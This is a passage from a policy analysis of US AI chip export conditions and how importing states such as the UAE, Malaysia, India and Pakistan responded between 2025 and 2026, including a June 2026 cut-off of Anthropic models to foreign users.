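Reputation is hard to separate from chip access. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years showing American companies that it was a reliable partner. G42 needed to impress, among others, the people who sold the chips and those who licensed them.

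The most plausible account is that G42 wanted a respectable safety policy because it needed American technology, and that the Seoul process set the policy's form and deadline. G42 also gave up little by adopting the policy, because its own models, such as the Arabic-language Jais, were well behind the frontier and unlikely to cross the policy's thresholds soon. The case is fairly encouraging for a supplier that wants importers to publish frameworks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would hold back a valuable model to keep its chips.

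### The nuclear precedent in the Gulf

The UAE had accepted strict terms for American technology before. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, the two usual ways to produce material for a bomb. American law requires a cooperation agreement before companies can export reactors, but it doesn't require the buyer to give up enrichment. Officials called the UAE's promise the "gold standard", and the UAE embassy now uses the same phrase for cooperation on AI.

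In return, the UAE got the nuclear reactors it wanted. A South Korean company led the construction of four at Barakah, using a design that contained American technology. The last began commercial operation in 2024, and together they supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The UAE gave up little that it was using, since it had no enrichment programme and had announced in 2008, before signing the agreement, that it would not start one. The agreement turned an existing policy into a binding duty, much as the American nuclear deal did with India's restraint over exports. The duty was also specific enough to check, because a country either has an enrichment plant or does not.

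Saudi Arabia has resisted the same promise for more than a decade. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would quickly follow, and in January 2025 the energy minister said the country intended to enrich and sell uranium. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments announced that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement. They promised strong non-proliferation standards in the announcement, but did not say that Saudi Arabia had given up enrichment.

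A softer nuclear deal for Saudi Arabia could also weaken the Emirati promise. The UAE's nuclear agreement entitles it to terms no less favourable than those of other Middle Eastern states without nuclear weapons, so it could ask to renegotiate. AI chip deals could create the same problem even without such a clause, because G42 and Humain compete for American partners and customers. G42 would have reason to object to expensive safety tests that Humain could skip.

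### What the July 2026 upgrade rewarded

In July 2026 BIS allowed Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Other companies there still need one. Saudi Arabia did not receive such an exemption.

BIS gave its reasons in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register. It pointed to "the close U.S.-UAE military and commercial partnership". The military reasons were decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The commercial reasons were trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS also cited the UAE's export-control system and its work with a resident American inspector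 to stop diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), adds that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI data centres with investment in American ones. Neither document gives model testing or G42's safety framework as a reason.

Security, investment and military help all counted towards the UAE's upgrade, but BIS did not rank them. The timing favours the military explanation, since the upgrade came less than five months after the war with Iran began. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links it to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. But G42's secure environment was already operating by then, and BIS might not have allowed licence-free sales without it. The US probably granted the upgrade because of the war and the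 investment, once good security had made it acceptable.

Any other company can apply to join the list. BIS says it will consider American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It does not list model testing as a factor.

The treatment of government agencies would also complicate any future safety condition. BIS approved all of them, including the defence ministry and armed forces, without publishing any terms on the models they might train. A foreign safety inspector would have more trouble getting into these agencies' data centres than into commercial ones.

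BIS also said it would favourably review chip licences involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, and gave no separate reason. MGX had invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Whatever the motive, other governments may conclude that private ties matter more than safety practices in licensing decisions.

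They have reason to study the case, because the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf or strategic partners (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026).

BIS did keep one strong condition. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must reapply to keep it. BIS did not define the phrase. If it means moving their headquarters or ownership to the United States, American law would apply to them much more directly, including any safety law Congress might later pass. That would give Washington more control than a safety condition on chips would, but few middle powers would let their leading AI company become American.

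## How importing states have responded to chip conditions since 2025

Most importers have had less to offer Washington than the UAE, and less warning. Since January 2025 they have responded to American chip terms in four ways. Some comply and enforce the terms on their own companies, while others bargain for an exemption or a better category. Some diversify, usually by finding a Chinese supplier, and some build data centres and models at home. Many do several at once. Malaysia, for example, told its data centres to follow the American rule of November 2026 months after its government had favoured Huawei's chips for a national project.

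The American terms concerned diversion, security and investment. Importing states' responses are therefore good evidence of how they treat chip conditions, but only indirect evidence of how they would treat a condition on AI safety.

### Compliance in Southeast Asia

Malaysia had a lot of investment to lose. Data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore contributed about RM38 billion each.

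In 2025, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia introduced its own export controls on American AI chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026, four days before the new American rule came out, the government was considering a further law. It would require companies planning a data centre to disclose its location, operator and the number of AI chips they would bring in. That day the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, saw no legal grounds for investigating the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but within a week Malaysia was investigating the unit.

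On 18 November Johari said that data centres should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. It also asked Washington to explain the licensing terms and what services operators could still provide to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia had its investment agency tell operators not to host or serve any of them.

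Turning away seven named companies does Malaysia little harm, but losing Chinese customers in general would do much more. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous estimate, but a property consultant in Johor, the centre of the Malaysian boom, also expected projects that rely on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money. If that is right, lenders will in effect enforce part of the American condition.

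Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transit point for chips going to China and would examine data centres more closely, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Earlier in the year, at the FBI's request, Indonesian officials searched the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks with no AI chips in them.

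On 27 November Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, set out three measures to address US AI chip export controls (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Ministries would agree on a common position, the government would do more to prevent misuse of data centres, and officials would ask Washington how to get licences. Hafid also urged operators to find out who their customers were and how they were using the computing power.

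By then, Dell and Supermicro had told clients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that Nvidia was not letting them ship server orders to those countries. Nobody outside Nvidia seemed to know whether the halt was temporary. BIS was still offering to consider licences case by case, but a buyer that met every American requirement could lose its supply because of a decision by the manufacturer, even if it had an assurance from the US government.

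On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, said that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). He also said that the United States looked forward to working with Singapore and Indonesia on secure exports.

### Bargaining for a better category

The Diffusion Rule left Poland, Switzerland, Portugal and much of Eastern Europe outside the group of countries that could buy American AI chips almost freely. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, objected, arguing that Poland belonged in that group. Two European commissioners said that EU countries should be able to buy the chips without limits because the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

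The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) largely agreed. It recommended adding the whole EU to the favoured group because EU countries posed little smuggling risk and were important markets for American cloud companies. Days later the Trump administration abandoned the rule. Poland got what it wanted without making a public concession, but American companies had also lobbied against the rule and probably had more influence.

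India also complained about its category. Carnegie thought the national cap of about 50,000 H100s would meet most countries' commercial needs but that India would soon reach it. India then pursued better access through wider deals with Washington. In February 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a joint plan for AI infrastructure in India. A year later, the two governments announced a framework for a trade agreement that included more trade in AI chips, and India signed the Pax Silica declaration the same month.

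India had other reasons to join Pax Silica. According to Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026), India gets 80–90% of its rare-earth magnets and related materials from China, and its electric-vehicle makers need the magnets for motors. China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. In May, Chinese magnet exports to India fell to their lowest level in five years. When China resumed sales, it required Indian buyers to certify that they would not re-export the materials to the United States.

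Indian companies accepted the Chinese condition because they faced production delays and had no other large supplier. India's long resistance to some American terms therefore does not reliably predict what its companies will accept when they need something immediately. The experience also gave India a reason to look for other suppliers, which Pax Silica offered.

Singapore asked for better treatment for its companies. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two ministries said in a joint statement that they were discussing "trusted access" for them with the American authorities. Without it, local data-centre operators remain at a disadvantage to their exempt American competitors.

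Brazil was less sure what to offer. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule groups the country with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why. The article suggests the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. The Brazilian government first responded by assessing the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, expects that the rule could affect private data centres that receive tax breaks and the government's purchase of a supercomputer.

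A country can bargain more easily if it knows how to qualify. Carnegie had criticised the Diffusion Rule for not specifying how a country could move into the favoured group, and suggested telling governments that this was possible without setting the conditions in advance. That would preserve Washington's bargaining power, but Brazil would still not know whether dropping one Chinese customer would be enough.

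### Pakistan and the Chinese alternative

Pakistan has less access to American chips than India does. The United States lists Pakistan in country group D:4 over missile concerns, so under the restored 2023 requirements a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips there. Sellers must also check the US export blacklist, which includes many Pakistani companies, mostly over the nuclear and missile programmes. Indian companies generally don't need a licence for the same chips. Friendlier relations with the Trump administration since 2025 have not changed Pakistan's status, although a military partnership with Washington helped the UAE leave the same group.

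Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025. The policy aims to train a million people in AI by 2030, finance start-ups and spread the use of AI in public services. Its provisions on risk mainly cover ethics, data protection and cybersecurity. It does not require developers to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and Pakistan has no near-frontier developer to which such a requirement would apply.

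Pakistan's data-centre plans are much larger than its likely supply of chips. In May 2025 the government set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. If AI received all of it, that could power a million of Nvidia's GB300s at two kilowatts per chip. Washington approved 35,000 for G42. The 2,000-megawatt figure is better understood as an invitation to investors and a way to use surplus electricity than as a plan to buy chips.

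Chinese companies already supply much of Pakistan's digital infrastructure. China Mobile owns Zong, one of the country's main mobile networks, and Huawei sells network equipment and trains Pakistani technicians. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan's internet-filtering system used technology from Geedge Networks, another Chinese company. Pakistan would therefore have fewer political and practical obstacles to using Chinese AI chips than most countries, but Huawei can barely meet demand in China.

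Pakistani developers can also rent American chips located in other countries, because the November limits on remote access are aimed mainly at Chinese customers. A licence requirement on shipments therefore makes it harder for Pakistan to host AI chips but does not stop its developers from using them.

Other governments remain open to Chinese AI technology. Malaysia has shown interest in Huawei, and according to an Antara News headline, Indonesia's economics minister has said there is room for both Chinese and American AI initiatives. So far, this openness has given these countries a fallback and some bargaining power, but they have obtained few Chinese AI chips.

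### India's attempt to build at home

India approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. By late 2025 the programme had gathered more than 38,000 AI processors, which researchers and start-ups could rent for less than a dollar an hour. Private companies supply most of them, and the government subsidises the price. The programme predates the Diffusion Rule, so the rule cannot have caused it. It relies on foreign chips, so it has made India more self-reliant in computing services than in hardware.

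India's effort to train its own models is harder to explain. The government invited proposals on 30 January 2025, less than three weeks after Washington announced the Diffusion Rule and ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. The same day, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The American rule may have strengthened the case for Indian models, but DeepSeek had also just made them look more affordable.

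The government first chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months. If the chips ran at 40% of their full speed throughout, they could perform about

4,096 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on AI models. Sarvam would have used some of that time for experiments and failed runs, and may have split the rest among several models. But the calculation suggests that a subsidised start-up could already train a model large enough for a safety condition to cover. In February 2026 Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters, built mainly to work well in Indian languages.

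A shortage of chips does not seem to be the main obstacle. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, published in October 2026, found that India was building AI computing capacity faster than it could use it. Indian customers left much of that capacity idle despite subsidised prices. Over the previous year, companies had promised more than $300 billion of data-centre investment, partly because of a 20-year tax holiday. Rhodium expected operating capacity to at least triple within three years and concluded that foreign cloud companies would use most of the new capacity to serve customers abroad.

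Rhodium also found that Indian developers had struggled to build frontier models from scratch, which made Chinese models attractive as a starting point. Adapting an open-weight Chinese model takes so few American chips that export controls would do little to prevent it.

If India's own developers leave chips idle, a supplier's threat to withhold more chips will not change much about how they work. It would do more harm to the companies building data centres for foreign customers, which may not train models at all. The threat could still work if those companies persuaded the government to regulate developers in order to protect their investments, but safety policy would then depend on lobbying by an industry with little direct interest in it.

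Indian states may also become less welcoming. Rhodium expects local opposition to grow as data centres use land, water and power but create fewer jobs than promised. Another weak point is that Chinese developers short of computing power could rent the idle capacity. Three weeks after Rhodium's report, the November rule required a licence for large rentals of this kind, including those from data centres in India.

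### The model cut-off of June 2026

The most dramatic interruption of 2026 involved access to AI models, not chips. In early June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then cut off both models worldwide without warning, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026).

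India raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit in Washington later that month. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said afterwards that American officials had given an assurance that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him more narrowly as saying that access would not be a problem "for trusted partners". Under the second version, Washington could still cut off a partner it no longer trusted.

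Both versions come from the Indian side. Krishnan described an understanding about future access, not a written agreement, and gave no date for restoring the two models. India later had reason to be cautious, because the November rule included Singapore even though it was a member of Pax Silica.

Krishnan said that the Americans were worried about how people might use the models and wanted to review some of them before release. Foreign users had therefore lost access because of the supplier's safety and security concerns, even though they had not broken any terms. No amount of testing or good record-keeping by an Indian company would have prevented the cut-off. In the earlier model, *q* measures this risk.

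The episode strengthened one argument for self-reliance. A government that uses an American model in hospitals or tax offices can lose access to it within a day, and owning a data centre does not help if the developer keeps the weights. An older model on the country's own servers would keep working. ANI reported that India was concerned about this kind of sudden disruption to public services.

It did less to strengthen the argument that India should train its own frontier models. That would take years and still require foreign chips, whereas an Indian agency could download a capable open-weight model immediately. The easiest protection against an American cut-off may therefore be a Chinese model, an outcome Washington did not want. India also kept asking for American models, and in October Rhodium still listed reliable access to frontier models among India's main demands.

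The cut-off also gives a supplier planning a safety condition less reason to reward importers with access to models instead of chips. In the illustrative bargain, a buyer offered model access would accept up to a 45% risk of being cut off undeservedly, but an annual risk of just over 11% reaches 45% over five years. One cut-off is too little evidence to estimate the annual risk, but after June 2026 a buyer could no longer treat it as remote.

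### Where changes in AI safety practice came from

Most of the countries discussed here took steps on AI governance between 2024 and 2026. The table lists these steps separately from the new checks on chips and customers, and gives the most likely cause of each.

| Country | AI safety or governance | New checks on chips or data centres | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Safety institute; largely voluntary guidelines; compulsory labels for AI-made media | None found | Domestic politics |
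| Pakistan | Ethics and data-protection aims in its 2025 policy | None found | Domestic plans for growth |
| Malaysia | Work on a general AI law | Export controls; proposed disclosure law; ban on serving seven companies | Domestic politics for the AI law, chip terms for the checks |
| Singapore | Safety institute and testing guidance | Talks on trusted access | Its own strategy for AI safety, chip terms for the talks |
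| Indonesia | No change linked to chips | Operators urged to check customers and workloads | Chip terms |
| Thailand | No change linked to chips | Promise of closer scrutiny | Chip terms |
| Brazil | AI bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | None by mid-November 2026 | Domestic politics, with European influence |
| Poland | Duties under the EU AI Act | None found | EU law |

India's record suggests how it might react to a stricter safety condition. In March 2024 its IT ministry advised companies to get the government's permission before offering AI models that were unreliable or not fully tested. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Its guidelines of November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, advised against a separate AI law for the time being, and proposed a national database of AI incidents. The compulsory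 labels followed in February 2026, out of concern about deepfakes.

India has a safety institute and may collect incident reports, so a supplier that required both would not change India's plans. Requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would change them, but India has already tried a mild form of that rule and dropped it under pressure from its own industry.

Foreign rules have had a clearer effect in Europe. The EU's AI Act, which became law before the Diffusion Rule, sets the duties of Polish developers of general-purpose models. The Act has also had influence in Switzerland, which is not an EU member. In September 2025 Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus, and said they had developed it with the Act's transparency requirements in mind. The Diffusion Rule imposed no comparable requirements on the model's developers. The EU's requirements apply to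 anyone who offers a model in its market, whether or not the US changes its export policy.

No supplier imposed a safety condition on chips for these countries, so their responses don't prove that one would fail. In Southeast Asia, governments acted within days when Washington made a specific request and their companies needed the chips. They restricted a few suspect companies and, in some cases, added checks that they could justify as ordinary law enforcement. They might respond as quickly to a request for a testing law, but it would take longer to write, and most of these countries have few developers it would affect.

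The Malaysian and Indonesian measures, like the records that the Diffusion Rule required of approved operators, could still help a safety regulator find the developers whose models need testing. But Malaysia's law is only a proposal, and Indonesia has announced no penalty for operators that ignore its request for the checks.
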